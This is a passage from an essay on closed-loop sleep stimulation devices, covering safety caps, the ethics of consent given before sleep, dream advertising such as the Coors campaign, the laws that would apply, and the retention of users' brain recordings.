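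1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at the usual 95% confidence level. For 10 people, that is 26%, and for 90 people it is about 3%. Horlacher and colleagues report that all adverse events were mild and passed without lasting effects, which rules out very common serious problems but not rare ones.

Small trials are more useful when they report adverse events in detail. *Evaluation of Safety and Acceptability of 40 Hz Amplitude-Modulated Auditory Stimulation*, a study of a related sound treatment for older people, reported 12 adverse events in six participants. The researchers attributed six of the events, all in two people, to the device. One participant withdrew because of persistent ear, jaw and neck pain, probably from the headphones. Describing the treatment only as "well tolerated" would have hidden this problem, which matters for any device people wear all night.

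### Testing the safeguards

Dose caps are the simplest protection because they limit the damage even when the learning software is wrong. Besides the rests already mentioned (10 to 20 seconds after every three to five waves), the Johns Hopkins review recommends one or two sounds per slow wave and alternating blocks of three to five minutes with and without stimulation. If each wave lasts 1.25 seconds, these recommendations together allow about 230 to 1,100 sounds per hour of suitable sleep, depending on how strictly they are read. They are based on how quickly the brain stops responding and are not tested safety limits.

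Volume needs its own cap, set for each person on a trial night. The review suggests starting 10 to 20 decibels above the quietest sound the person can hear. The device should enforce the caps in a part of the system that neither the app nor the server can change, to protect against tampering and bad updates.

Rules that stop stimulation after an arousal are necessary, but if the software misses arousals, it can keep raising the volume because it classifies disturbed sleep as quiet sleep. A safer rule would lower the volume after an arousal, wait several nights before raising it again, and stop stimulation whenever the signal was too poor to show an arousal.

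Random sham nights would show whether the treatment still works and whether it is disturbing sleep. Horlacher and colleagues' muted weeks show that this is practical at home. But with one silent night a week, detecting a medium-sized effect on a nightly score would take about 37 weeks by the same standards as before. Larger harms would show up sooner, and a company could find smaller ones by pooling data from many users. Effects that carry over from one night to the next would make the comparison less reliable.

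Morning reports can reveal problems that sensors miss. In the home study of foreign words, people's reports of being woken identified, without any EEG, the group whose memory suffered. But sleepers don't remember most brief arousals, and they often misjudge their sleep. More than 45% of Nguyen and colleagues' participants wrongly believed at the start that they fell asleep within 20 minutes. The system should therefore reduce the dose after a bad report, but should not increase it on the basis of a good report alone.

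Locking the settings after a few calibration nights would keep the treatment close to the one researchers tested. But the device could not then adjust to ageing, illness or a new medicine, and a bad calibration would stay in place until someone noticed. The best compromise for now is probably to let the software reduce or stop stimulation by itself, but to require that the user approve, while awake, any increase in dose or new kind of stimulus before it is used.

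## Consent from a person who is asleep

Asking users to approve changes while they are awake only helps if their consent remains valid while they sleep. For quiet sounds and familiar cues it usually does, for much the same reason that a patient's consent to surgery remains valid under anaesthetic. But sleep devices differ from surgery in ways that matter most when software can change the treatment overnight, or when a sleeper does something that might mean "stop".

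### The conditions of consent

During the twentieth century, informed consent replaced the assumption that the doctor knows best, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. In research, the Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments, called voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Another reference entry titled *Informed Consent* lists the usual elements as disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself. In *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* (2025), the philosopher Angela Sun argues that people must also be able to withdraw consent to anything done to their bodies.

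| Condition | In the evening | During sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to make this particular decision | Usually present, unless the person is drunk, sedated or exhausted | Absent, except perhaps in a lucid dream |
| Information about what will happen | Possible, as far as anybody knows what will happen | The sleeper keeps what they learned but can't take in anything new, such as a change of settings |
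| Freedom from pressure | Depends on who wants the person to use the device | The same as in the evening |
| Freedom to withdraw | Complete | Mostly lost until the person wakes |

A sleeper, unlike an anaesthetised patient, can wake up. If a stimulus is loud or painful, the sleeper will probably wake and take the headband off. This offers little protection against gentle stimuli, and designers try to make theirs too gentle to notice.

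### The argument from surgery

The case for advance consent has four premises and a conclusion.

1. An informed adult who is under no pressure can permit other people to do things to their body that would otherwise be wrong.
2. This permission can cover things that happen while the adult is unconscious.
3. The permission lasts until the person withdraws it, and falling asleep does not withdraw it.
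4. Stimulating a sleeper's brain is similar enough to cases in which advance permission clearly works.
5. Therefore, a person can consent in the evening to stimulation during the night.

Few people would dispute the first premise, which applies even to a haircut. Surgery supports the second, although emergency surgery is a poor example. The philosopher Enoch describes an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion to survive but can't give the consent doctors would normally need. If the doctors are still right to go ahead, something other than actual consent must justify it.

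Optional surgery is a better test. Sun imagines a surgeon who repairs a patient's broken nose and also reshapes it, although the patient had refused cosmetic work. The patient wakes up delighted, but the surgeon has still wronged him. What the patient said while awake determined what the surgeon was allowed to do while he was unconscious, so the reshaping would have been permissible if he had agreed to it.

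On the third premise, *Fickle consent* (Dougherty, 2013) points out that a person ruled by their own past decisions is still ruling themselves. People do this whenever they keep a promise or follow a plan. Sun is stricter about advance consent, but she accepts that properly informed consent stays valid until the person revokes it. Dorf on Law's *Immediate Sexual Advance Directives* (2016) adds that a sleeper is the same person they were the night before and can confirm the next morning that they got what they wanted. The post is about sex, and it says any such permission must be explicit.

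The fourth premise is the weakest.

### How sleep devices differ from surgery

During an operation, a medical team watches the patient and can respond to unexpected problems. Patients rely on this when they consent, because nobody can list every complication beforehand. In many sleep experiments, researchers also watched the recordings and paused the sounds by hand. At home, the device must detect problems without supervision, and it may miss many arousals. Users can accept that risk only if someone has explained it to them.

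An operation usually happens once, whereas a headband may run for years on a setting chosen on the first evening. Sun compares this kind of commitment to agreeing to wear a dress, unaltered, to a gala in a year's time. You may know everything about the dress but not whether your body or taste will have changed. Similarly, a headband user might develop epilepsy or start a new medicine. Headband users do have one advantage over surgical patients, which is that they can reconsider every morning. To do this well, they need to know how the night went, and people forget most of their brief arousals.

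Most surgery treats an illness or injury, but many sleep devices promise healthy people a better memory or more restful sleep. People can consent to procedures they don't medically need, as they do with cosmetic surgery. But doctors can reasonably assume that Enoch's patient would want the transfusion because she needs it to live. Nobody can assume that a stranger would want to hear clicks all night, so the justification for playing them depends entirely on what the user agreed to. Described honestly, timed clicks enlarge slow waves but may not improve memory or sleep. Someone who agreed because an advertisement promised a sharper memory has not given informed consent. *Sleep for cognitive enhancement* warns that sleepers' unconsciousness, reduced control and vulnerability may raise ethical problems that other kinds of enhancement do not.

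Adaptive systems are the hardest to compare with surgery. A surgeon can describe an operation in advance, even if some details depend on what the surgeon finds. If software chooses its own stimuli, not even its designers know exactly what it will do. The user could agree to a range, such as pink noise only, in deep sleep only, at no more than 45 decibels. This is reasonable, just as it is reasonable for surgical patients to consent without approving each stitch. But if the range is as wide as "whatever improves your sleep score", the user learns almost nothing about what the software will do. The worked example in the previous section showed that the number of extra arousals can depend on how the software calculates its score, so users need to know what the software is designed to increase as well as which stimuli it may use.

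Dreams are hard to predict even when the device is simple, and a neutral theme such as a tree can produce an alarming dream. *Dream engineering* notes that most current methods require some preparation while awake, so people usually know which theme or memory the device will target. A 2014 experiment was an exception. Smokers smelled cigarettes together with rotten fish while they slept, and Discover reports that after one night they smoked significantly less over the following week. The same pairing did not work when people were awake. If a method needs no preparation, someone could use it on a sleeper who had never heard of it.

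### Consent that must be conscious throughout

The best-known ruling against advance consent is the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. J.A.* (2011). A woman agreed to let her long-term partner choke her until she lost consciousness. When she regained consciousness, he was performing a sexual act on her. She told the police that she had not consented to it, but retracted this at trial. The court ruled by six votes to three that advance consent would not have been valid even if she had given it, and it restored the man's conviction.

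ABlawg's *Consciousness and Consent in Sexual Assault Cases*, a legal commentary, sets out the majority's reasons. Canada's Criminal Code defines consent as voluntary agreement to "the sexual activity in question". The majority took this to mean conscious agreement to every act, with the freedom to change one's mind at any point. They also thought unconscious people were open to exploitation, because if a partner did anything slightly different from what the person had wanted, the person could not object and might never find out.

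The dissenting judges thought advance consent lasts until the person revokes it. They objected that the majority's rule would make it a sexual assault to kiss a sleeping spouse who had expressly asked for the kiss. The majority admitted that the legal definition of consent might seem unrealistic in some situations, but said only Parliament should change it.

The law in England and Wales is less settled. The Public Defender Service's *Is ‘advance consent to sexual activity’ a defence?* explains that courts there presume that a sleeping person did not consent, but that a defendant can bring evidence to the contrary. In 2010, the Court of Appeal suggested, in a remark that was not part of its decision, that consent given before falling asleep could provide a defence. The article argues that this was wrong because a sleeping person has no capacity to consent.

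The Canadian ruling does not apply to sleep devices, because the judges were interpreting a law on sexual assault. Wise Law Blog (2011) quotes the majority's explanation that surgery is different, partly because Parliament gave special protection to doctors who operate for a patient's benefit. Requiring conscious consent throughout would be too strict as a general moral rule, because it would forbid planned surgery under general anaesthetic and nearly all research that stimulates people during sleep.

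However, some of the majority's concerns apply to sleep devices. Sleepers can't know what a device played unless it keeps a reliable record. They also can't object when an adaptive system departs from the settings they expected, as it is designed to do. The case also shows that a "yes" can be hard to interpret. The man had two earlier convictions for assaulting the same woman, and the trial judge thought her change of story was typical of domestic violence. A controlling partner could also pressure someone to wear a headband, or change its settings from a phone.

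A quiet click is less serious than sexual contact, and Sun limits her argument to serious cases. She notes that people need much less information to consent to someone brushing past them on a crowded bus. Headband users also usually start the device themselves, much as they would set an alarm clock, and Sun suggests that people may be free to hold themselves to their past decisions even when nobody else may. But an alarm clock does only what its owner set it to do. The more a company's software controls the stimulation during the night, the more the user is letting somebody else act on their body.

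### Signs of refusal during the night

Dougherty and Sun agree that a clear-headed refusal overrides earlier consent. They disagree about people who aren't thinking clearly. Dougherty imagines a patient who chooses surgery without anaesthetic, then begs the surgeon to stop. He finds it plausible that the surgeon may ignore the plea, because pain and fear have disturbed the patient's judgement. Sun thinks the plea counts. She argues that consent should be hard to give and easy to withdraw, because acting on someone's body without permission wrongs them, while holding back usually doesn't.

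Hardly any sleeper would meet Dougherty's standard of clear thinking, so his rule would let a device ignore almost anything short of full waking. He puts present wishes first partly because people can ask each other what they want now, whereas memories of past consent are unreliable. The reverse is true of a sleep device, because the app records the evening's settings and the sleeper's movements are ambiguous. Sun's low standard for withdrawal is still the better guide for most sleep devices, because a missed refusal could make the user lose sleep or leave them in pain, while a needless pause deprives them of a benefit that may not exist.

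People turn over and have brief arousals even without a device, so stirring isn't a decision to refuse stimulation. A device should still pause when the sleeper stirs, because another sound could disturb them further. *Dissent-Sensitive Permissions* describes permission that lasts only until someone objects, such as the permission people give to be bumped on a busy street. Users could give this permission at bedtime and choose which movements count as an objection.

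Pulling off the headband is stronger evidence of refusal. The person may only have been too hot, but the device can't distinguish the two, so it should stay off until they turn it back on while awake. Taking off the wearable part may not stop some devices. Horowitz and colleagues describe a system in which a bedside speaker infers the sleep stage from sound and signals a mask or necklace to release a scent. The speaker doesn't touch the sleeper, so it might keep triggering the scent from a mask left on the pillow. Such a system should detect when the mask comes off, or have a large stop button that a half-awake person can reach.

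Distress during a dream is harder to interpret, because someone who shouts "stop" may be talking to a character in the dream. Stopping the stimulation is usually safest, but it could withhold a treatment when the person most needs it. In the nightmare trial, the piano chord was meant to remind people of a better ending while they dreamt. Before starting this kind of treatment, patients could decide whether the sound should continue when their heart rate rises.

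The eye-signal experiments show that some lucid dreamers can follow instructions and answer questions, so they can refuse more clearly than other sleepers. A dreamer and a laboratory could agree in advance on a signal for "stop", and the laboratory should act on it immediately. It should not accept a signal as permission for something new, such as a stronger current. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes capacity as the ability to make a particular decision, so a dreamer might be able to ask for a pause without being able to weigh a new risk.

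Few people could rely on such a signal, since most of the experienced lucid dreamers in the puzzle experiment never gave one. It also offers no protection during deep sleep, when devices play most of their clicks. The absence of a signal doesn't mean the person agrees, because they may not be lucid.

### Binding one's future self

A user might decide in the evening that the stimulation should continue even if they later signal for it to stop. Odysseus makes a similar arrangement in Homer's *Odyssey*. He wants to hear the Sirens' song, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be released.

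Psychiatry has a formal kind of advance consent called a self-binding directive. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* describes it as a document in which a person agrees in advance to involuntary treatment during a future mental health crisis. The patient and a member of the treatment team sign it together, and the patient can't revoke it during the kind of crisis it covers. Dutch law has allowed these directives since 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that very few people have completed one. According to *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, the main concern is how to be sure that a person's capacity is impaired when clinicians use the directive.

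*Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* argues that advance agreements to override a person's later refusal are unsuitable for people who receive animal organs, because these patients don't expect a period of impaired judgement. Sleepers expect one every night, so this objection doesn't apply to them. But psychiatric directives of this kind are meant to prevent serious harm, and clinicians can judge whether the expected crisis has begun. A headband that ignored a refusal would usually do so for a small or uncertain benefit, and nobody would be there to check whether the sleeper was refusing out of confusion or because an electrode was burning their skin.

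Philosophers disagree about whether even a calm refusal overrides earlier consent. Dougherty discusses Andy Egan's version of the story, in which the Sirens' song changes what Odysseus wants without driving him mad. He calmly asks the crew to untie him so that he can stay and listen. Dougherty thinks they should, but when he asked an audience of philosophers for a show of hands, they voted 27 to 10 that the crew could keep him tied up. A lucid dreamer who calmly prefers the current dream to the plan made that evening is in a similar position.

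Sun argues that people have no authority to take away their future self's power to protect their own body. She accepts that a family may be right to commit a suicidal relative to hospital against their will. But she thinks the relative's pleas still have moral weight, which is why the family may reasonably feel guilty. Slightly improving someone's memory for word pairs is a much weaker reason to override them than preventing their suicide.

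When what a person agreed to before sleep conflicts with what they want while asleep, the conflict is easier to settle than in psychiatric care, because treatment can usually wait until another night. If a sleeper refuses stimulation, the device should stop until morning, when the person can decide whether to try again. They lose at most one night of treatment. If a dreamer wants more stimulation than the evening's settings allow, the device should stay within those settings.

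People may also change their minds afterwards. The philosopher Eric Chwang defends consent given after the event. As Sun describes Chwang's view, people who say they don't mind an intervention express the same attitude whether they say it before or after. Sun replies that the patient who loved his new nose had still been wronged. Morning approval of a sleep device is also open to doubt because a stimulus that changed someone's memories or preferences might change how they felt about receiving it, though this is only a prediction.

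### People who can't decide for themselves

Parents can give permission for a child, but the child's own wishes matter too. Sun argues that children should keep some control over their bodies because they feel pain and fear even if they can't make fully autonomous choices. She accepts that parents may sometimes force necessary medical treatment on a young child. A parent might reasonably press a reluctant child to try a doctor-recommended epilepsy treatment. If the aim is only a better mark in a vocabulary test and the child refuses at bedtime, the parent should accept the refusal.

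*Consent's Dominion* argues that a competent person can give valid advance consent to sex with their partner after developing dementia, provided that they remain the same person. If so, advance consent to quiet sounds during sleep should be easier to defend. But a person with advanced dementia may never be able to reconsider that consent, as a healthy sleeper can the next morning. *Sexual Advance Directives* (2011) suggests a "consensus of consents", which combines earlier consent with agreement at the time. Under this rule, a carer could use a headband only if the person had asked for it before losing capacity and accepted it at bedtime. Pushing it away would count as refusal. The carer would have little reason to insist, because timed sounds have not reliably improved memory in people with cognitive impairment.

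### Bed partners, employers and trials

Earbuds keep most of their sound private, but a bedside speaker or a scent also reaches anyone else in the bed. Sounds timed to one person's slow waves arrive at random points in their partner's. Roüast and colleagues found that random sounds can disturb slow waves, though the effect on a partner would depend on how much sound reached them. Partners should be able to veto a speaker or scent, but this veto doesn't extend to earbuds they can't hear.

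An employer could offer headbands to night-shift workers, who might accept for fear of losing their jobs. Canadian law addresses a similar problem with sexual consent, which is invalid if obtained by abusing a position of trust, power or authority. Horowitz and colleagues' principles for dream engineers rule out demands that people change their sleep or dreams. An employer could reduce the pressure by making sure managers never learn who uses the device. An army that orders soldiers to use one can't claim to have their consent. It would have to justify compulsion, and the evidence that these devices work is too weak for that.

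In a blinded trial, such as Horlacher and colleagues' home study, researchers can't tell volunteers which treatment they are getting. Participants can still give informed consent if they know the risks and know that sounds will play only on some nights, chosen by chance. If the comparison nights use random sounds, participants should know that these may be worse than silence. Researchers who hid the stimulation, or secretly targeted a particular memory or dream theme, would be running an experiment that participants had not agreed to.

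### Ways to strengthen consent

Designers could make advance consent more reliable in several ways, but each leaves something unsolved.

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Itemised permissions for clicks, memory cues, dream themes and electric current, each with a maximum dose | Users know which kinds of stimulation they have accepted | People may agree without reading, and nobody can list effects that researchers haven't found |
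| A nightly opt-in | An old choice can't run on for months | The choice can become a habit, and people may make it when drunk or exhausted |
| Limits on content | Users have some protection even if they don't read the terms | Somebody has to set the limits, and an approved theme can still lead to a bad dream |
| A log that users can read in the morning | Users can find out what happened and decide about the next night | It comes too late for the night itself and omits arousals the device missed |
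| Renewed consent after updates | A company can't replace the treatment without asking | People may accept just to keep the device working |

Itemised permissions are most useful when they describe effects as well as stimuli. Memory cues can strengthen one memory and weaken a related one, so a user who agrees to "play my vocabulary words" hasn't been told about an effect they might want to know about. A longer form may not help the user understand. Polls described in *Informed Consent* found that most US physicians thought informed consent meant a signed form or a disclosure, neither of which shows that the patient understood.

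Asking people to opt in every night may be excessive for quiet clicks, and permission for those could expire after a month instead. A nightly opt-in makes more sense for a new dream theme, because a theme that seemed harmless last week may be upsetting after a bereavement. This fits Sun's view that people need more information when more is at stake.

Horowitz and colleagues promise not to help incubate dreams that people haven't expressly requested, but they admit they have little control over how others use open-source tools. A stricter limit on content would allow only cues the user had learned while awake. This would prevent hidden learning during sleep but also rule out potentially useful treatments like the one for smokers.

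A log addresses the Canadian judges' concern that an unconscious person may never learn what happened. It should record every stimulus, its volume, each pause and any change the software made, and neither the company nor a partner should be able to edit it. In a blinded trial, an independent monitor could keep the log until the trial ends so that participants don't learn which nights had stimulation. Outside trials, some users may not want to read a list of their arousals every morning, and worrying about it could make their sleep worse.

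Companies could separate security fixes from changes to the treatment, so that users can refuse a new treatment without leaving the device open to attack. Adaptive systems also change the treatment between updates, so they should require new consent before going beyond the range the user approved. Even then, many small changes within that range could add up to a treatment the user would have refused if someone had described it at the start.

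## Advertising and persuasion during sleep

Consent given before sleep is least reliable when the company behind a device earns money by changing what its users want. A brewer, a games company and a fast-food chain have run campaigns built around dreams, and in 2021 dream researchers called for rules to stop the practice. The participants in those campaigns had volunteered, and the companies did most of their persuading before anyone fell asleep. A few small experiments suggest that smells or words presented during sleep can change a habit or a preference, but nobody has shown that overnight advertising increases sales.

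### The Coors campaign

Anheuser-Busch had exclusive rights to advertise beer during the 2021 Super Bowl, so its rival Molson Coors announced a commercial that would run in people's dreams. *The Nightmare of Dream Advertising* (Marlan, 2023), a law review article, describes the 90-second film meant to prompt the dreams. A translucent figure flies past snow-capped mountains, streams and Coors trademarks, and a talking fish holds a can of beer. MediaPost's *Coors Says It Will Help You Dream Ad It Can't Show You* reported that people at home were told to watch the film three times and then sleep with an eight-hour soundscape playing. In return, they got free or discounted beer.

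The company also tried the film on 18 people in Los Angeles, with help from Deirdre Barrett, a dream researcher at Harvard. In a clip in KUNC's *The consequences of hacking our dreams* (2021), a member of the team asks participants to tell themselves as they fall asleep that they want to dream about the video. One participant, a travel writer, later said she had dreamt of dropping Coors cans from a plane while people below cheered. Futurism reports that a focus group followed, and that it made her feel "like lab rats".

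In its press release, Coors Light promised to "shape and compel your subconscious". The campaign's awards entry on the website Love the Work describes a "legitimate dream study" of 25 people, although other accounts give the number as 18. The company credited the campaign with an 8% rise in sales, but cheap beer, news coverage and a livestream of the singer Zayn Malik asleep could have raised sales without affecting anyone's dreams.

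Five of the 18 participants (28%) reported dreaming of Coors, but with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 53%. According to Gizmodo's *No, Brands Can't Target Ads At Your Dreams*, nearly all the participants were paid actors, and the company had released no data. The film showed the product, so all the participants could guess which dreams the company wanted to hear about. Nobody reported a comparison group or a separate test of the soundscape, the only part that played while people slept.

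Two earlier campaigns relied entirely on what people did before bed. In 2020, Microsoft asked experienced gamers to play its new Xbox before going to sleep, then turned their dreams into animated advertisements. In 2018, Burger King said a burger with a green bun had made nightmares 3.5 times as common. According to Marlan, this claim was based on seven people who had a nightmare after eating the burger and two who had one without eating it. If each group had 50 people, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six.

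### The open letter and the 77% figure

In June 2021, the sleep and dream researchers Robert Stickgold, Antonio Zadra and Adam Haar Horowitz published an open letter against dream advertising, with 35 other signatories. Haar Horowitz had led the work on the Dormio device, so the warning came partly from people who build these tools. The signatories called for "new protective policies" and urged the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to extend its policy on subliminal advertising to sleep. Subliminal messages are too faint or brief for people to notice. The signatories' main fear was that smart speakers, which they said 40 million Americans had in their bedrooms, could one day play advertisements overnight with or without permission.

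Barrett replied that the letter exaggerated the campaign. The film ran on the company's website, so people had to look for it, and she said the method works only if the dreamer concentrates on the chosen theme. She also thought the FTC's policy was already broad enough to cover the letter's scenarios. Barrett had worked on the campaign, but her description fits Coors's instructions. Her reply doesn't address the smart speakers, because someone already asleep can't choose whether to concentrate.

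News reports and Marlan's article often support the warning with the claim that 77% of companies planned to try dream advertising by 2025. The figure comes from *Did Covid Kill the Techlash?* (Charney and Kawles, 2021), a survey for the New York branch of the American Marketing Association. They asked 411 individual marketers, not companies, about several technologies, including "dream-tech", which their report defines as "playing ads right before people sleep to influence their dreams". The figure therefore doesn't cover advertising to people who are already asleep.

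The answers are also hard to believe. The 77% said they would "deploy more" dream-tech within three years, although hardly any company had deployed it at all. The marketers were about equally keen on everything else in the survey:

| Technology | Marketers who planned to deploy more |
|---|---|
| Augmented reality | 80% |
| Virtual reality | 80% |
| AI assistants | 78% |
| Personalised advertising | 77% |
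| **Dream-tech** | **77%** |
| Smart speakers | 76% |
| Micro-influencers | 76% |
| Internet-connected appliances | 75% |
| Shopping across several channels | 75% |

Between 75% and 80% of the marketers said yes to each item, so they may have been agreeing out of habit or general enthusiasm. Charney and Kawles themselves call the dream-tech result "curious", and Marlan accepts that the numbers may be inflated. The survey is weak evidence that marketers had such plans. Consumers' answers varied more. Of the 506 surveyed, 38% viewed dream-tech favourably, 32% opposed it and the rest were unsure.

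### Changing habits, attitudes and preferences

The best evidence that stimulation during sleep can change behaviour comes from the smoking experiment mentioned in the section on consent. In *Olfactory aversive conditioning during sleep reduces cigarette-smoking behavior* (2014), Arzi and colleagues recruited 66 smokers who wanted to quit. Participants recorded every cigarette they smoked for a week before and a week after a single session in which they smelled cigarettes together with a very unpleasant odour.

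| When the smells came | Change in smoking over the next week |
|---|---|
| N2 sleep | Down 34.4% (±30.1) |
| REM sleep | Down 11.9% (±19.2) |
| Awake | No significant reduction |

Two other groups of sleepers smelled either the unpleasant odours alone or both odours at separate times, and they cut down less. The pairing itself therefore seems to matter. Unlike in targeted memory reactivation, the smokers apparently learned a new association while asleep. If the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations and the results follow a bell curve, about one in eight people in the N2 group did not cut down at all.

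The groups were small, the diaries relied on honest counting, and nobody followed the smokers for longer than a week. Cellini and Parma (2015), in a commentary with the same title, point out that similar learning while awake had faded within eight weeks. They also ask whether the method works only on people who already want to change, as all these smokers did. This matters for advertising because advertisers usually want to create a desire the sleeper doesn't yet have.

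No direct replication has settled whether the smoking result holds. The nearest test used a different method and found no effect. Zhu, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Exposure to Olfactory Alcohol Cues During Non-rapid Eye Movement Sleep*, released the smell of alcohol while 18 men with alcohol dependence slept, and plain water vapour for 17 others. They hoped that smelling alcohol without drinking any would weaken the men's craving, but it fell no further than in the water group. The test was unlikely to find an effect because the men, who were in hospital, mostly reported almost no craving to begin with (a median of 0.3 or less on a scale of 0 to 10) and slept for only about half an hour. The smell also wasn't paired with anything unpleasant, so the result doesn't contradict the smoking study.

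An attempt to change attitudes during sleep failed to replicate. In 2015, Hu and colleagues had 40 people practise associations that contradicted racial and gender stereotypes, with a different sound for each kind of training. They then replayed one of the sounds during a nap. The matching bias fell on a reaction-time test and was still lower a week later. In 2019, Humiston and Wamsley repeated the procedure with 31 people, and the sounds did not reduce bias. Even if the original result had held up, the method required people to do the training while awake first.

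Marlan also describes a study by Ai and colleagues (2018) in which a recording repeated the name "M&M's" or "Skittles" while people napped. Afterwards, they were willing to pay more for the sweets they had heard named. The recording had no such effect on people who were awake. This is the closest experiment to an overnight advertisement, and its participants weren't trying to break a habit. But Marlan doesn't say how much more people would pay. Both brands were also familiar, so the experiment doesn't show that a recording could make sleepers want a product they had never heard of.

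### Whether sleep differs from ordinary advertising

Stickgold argues that people who are awake have "filters" for judging and ignoring advertisements, whereas a sleeping brain treats whatever becomes active as its own thought. If so, a sleeper can't remember that a brewer paid for the message or decide that its claim is silly. Sleepers may also not remember hearing the message, in which case they can't complain about it, boycott the brand or discount the claim, as they could with a billboard.

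Critics also object that advertising during sleep would take away people's only long break from advertisements. Marlan cites an estimate that Americans already encounter more than 3,000 a day. Stickgold and his co-authors also worry that advertisements could interfere with the brain's processing of the day's memories. The campaigns so far have promoted beer, video games and fast food, all of which Marlan says can be addictive.

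Sceptics reply that the effect is unproven and that everyone so far has volunteered. Barrett told Science magazine that barely any research showed that sounds during sleep affect people once they wake up. Don Marti, a former strategist at Mozilla, told Gizmodo that advertisers couldn't measure whether a dream had worked, because nobody can click on it. But an app could test this without knowing what anybody had dreamt, by playing a jingle to half its users, chosen at random, and comparing what the two halves bought the next day.

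The sceptics are right about the evidence, but an advertisement can do harm without persuading anyone. A jingle could wake people, as the recordings of foreign words did in the home study. People could also reasonably object to a company secretly trying to influence them in their sleep, even if the attempt fails.

Participants in the Coors trial volunteered, which answers most objections to it, but that defense doesn't help a company that hides what it plays. Marlan goes further, suggesting that perhaps nobody can properly consent to dream advertising, because people don't know, while awake, what their sleeping minds will make of it. That argument is too broad, since it would also rule out the nightmare treatment with the piano chord. Marlan more modestly proposes requiring the kind of informed consent used in medical research, including a description of the procedure and its foreseeable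 risks.

### Laws against manipulation

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and to affect their choices about a product. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The FTC tells small businesses that subliminal messages that could affect consumers' behaviour would be deceptive, but adds that most experts think such messages don't work. As of 2023, the FTC had never taken action against a subliminal message.

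Marlan argues that dream advertising is subliminal and could therefore be illegal already. The argument is strong for sounds that a company plays secretly at night, but much weaker for the Coors film, which people watched while awake. Marlan also claims that dreams are so irrational that any advertisement inside one is misleading, but a company hasn't deceived a viewer just because the viewer later has a strange dream. Marlan relies partly on the Coors sales figures and the alarm in the open letter to show that dream advertising affects purchases, but neither is good evidence of that. Marlan accepts that if volunteers' consent counts, the FTC might be able to act only against future, hidden forms of overnight advertising.

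The European Union's AI Act deals with manipulation in Article 5, which has applied since February 2025. It bans an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
2. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
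3. This causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, the harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how vulnerable the people affected are, and whether small harms add up. The ban does not cover ordinary lawful persuasion. The threshold of significant harm is the main obstacle to using Article 5 against advertising, because most unwanted purchases are small.

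UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has taken the most direct approach. Its Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology came into force on 12 November 2025 (Smedley, 2025). Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* reports that the Recommendation calls on governments to prohibit using neurotechnology for marketing during sleep. Such a ban would not depend on proof that the marketing works or causes harm. But UN News (2025) describes the Recommendation as non-binding guidance, so it restricts companies only where governments turn it into law.

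### A jingle in REM sleep

Suppose a free sleep app uses machine learning to estimate when its user is in REM sleep, then quietly plays a soft-drink brand's jingle. The brand pays the developer for each night. The table compares a version that hides this from users with one that explains it clearly and plays the jingle only if they switch it on in return for a discount.

| Rule | Hidden jingle | Jingle the user switched on |
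|---|---|---|
| US ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Probably deceptive | Probably lawful if the explanation is accurate |
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Probably not banned for a soft drink, because significant harm is unlikely | Even less likely to be banned |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Governments should prohibit it if the app counts as neurotechnology | The same |

The FTC could argue that the developer misled people about the app, since many would refuse to install a sleep aid if they knew it played advertisements all night. It would not have to prove that the jingle sells drinks. A sentence deep in the terms of service probably wouldn't protect the developer, because the FTC looks at the overall impression a company gives. If users knew about the jingle and could easily turn it off, it would be hard to call the practice deceptive or to say they couldn't avoid any harm.

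Under the AI Act, the product matters more. A jingle for a betting site, played every night to people with a gambling problem, could plausibly lead to serious financial harm. Regulators would still need evidence that the jingle was likely to change people's behaviour, which is harder to show because the app plays it during REM sleep. Learned cues in REM sleep did not improve memory on average in Hu and colleagues' meta-analysis, and the smokers who smelled the odours in REM sleep cut down only about a third as much as those who smelled them in N2. Article 5 would not apply if the app just played the jingle at 4 am without using AI.

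Governments that follow UNESCO's advice would have to decide what counts as neurotechnology. An app that reads EEG from a headband clearly qualifies, but one that guesses the sleep stage from movement and plays sounds through the phone might not, even if both play the sleeper the same advertisement.

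## Use of night-time brain recordings

A company can profit from recordings of its customers' sleep even if it never plays them any sounds. In November 2026, an investigation by *Science* magazine found that the maker of the Muse headband had trained an AI model on about 50,000 hours of users' brain recordings without explicitly telling them. In the United States, only a few states have privacy laws that mention such data, and those laws are new.

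### What a device needs to keep

A closed-loop device has to record brain activity, but it needs only a short stretch of the recording at any moment. The phase predictors described earlier use the last second or two of EEG, and the sleep-staging programs use about 30 to 80 seconds. A device could delete the signal after using it. Xu and colleagues' earpiece chip does its own staging, so the recording doesn't have to leave the device.

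Companies have some good reasons to keep more than a log of sounds and pauses, such as adjusting the settings to each person or investigating a fault. But users can check what happened overnight from the log, without the raw EEG. Complete recordings are mainly useful for developing better software, which helps the company and its future customers more than the person recorded.

Suppose a headband has four channels, measures each 256 times a second and stores each measurement in two bytes. It would produce 59 megabytes of data in an eight-hour night and about 21.5 gigabytes in a year, which fits on a phone. A year of nightly use comes to 2,920 hours of recordings, a large amount by the standards of brain research. The table compares this with Muse's recordings and with two training sets that *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes.

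| Recordings | Hours |
|---|---|
| Typical training set for a program that detects epilepsy | 80 |
| One person's sleep for a year | 2,920 |
| Training set of BrainWave, a general brain model | Over 40,000 |
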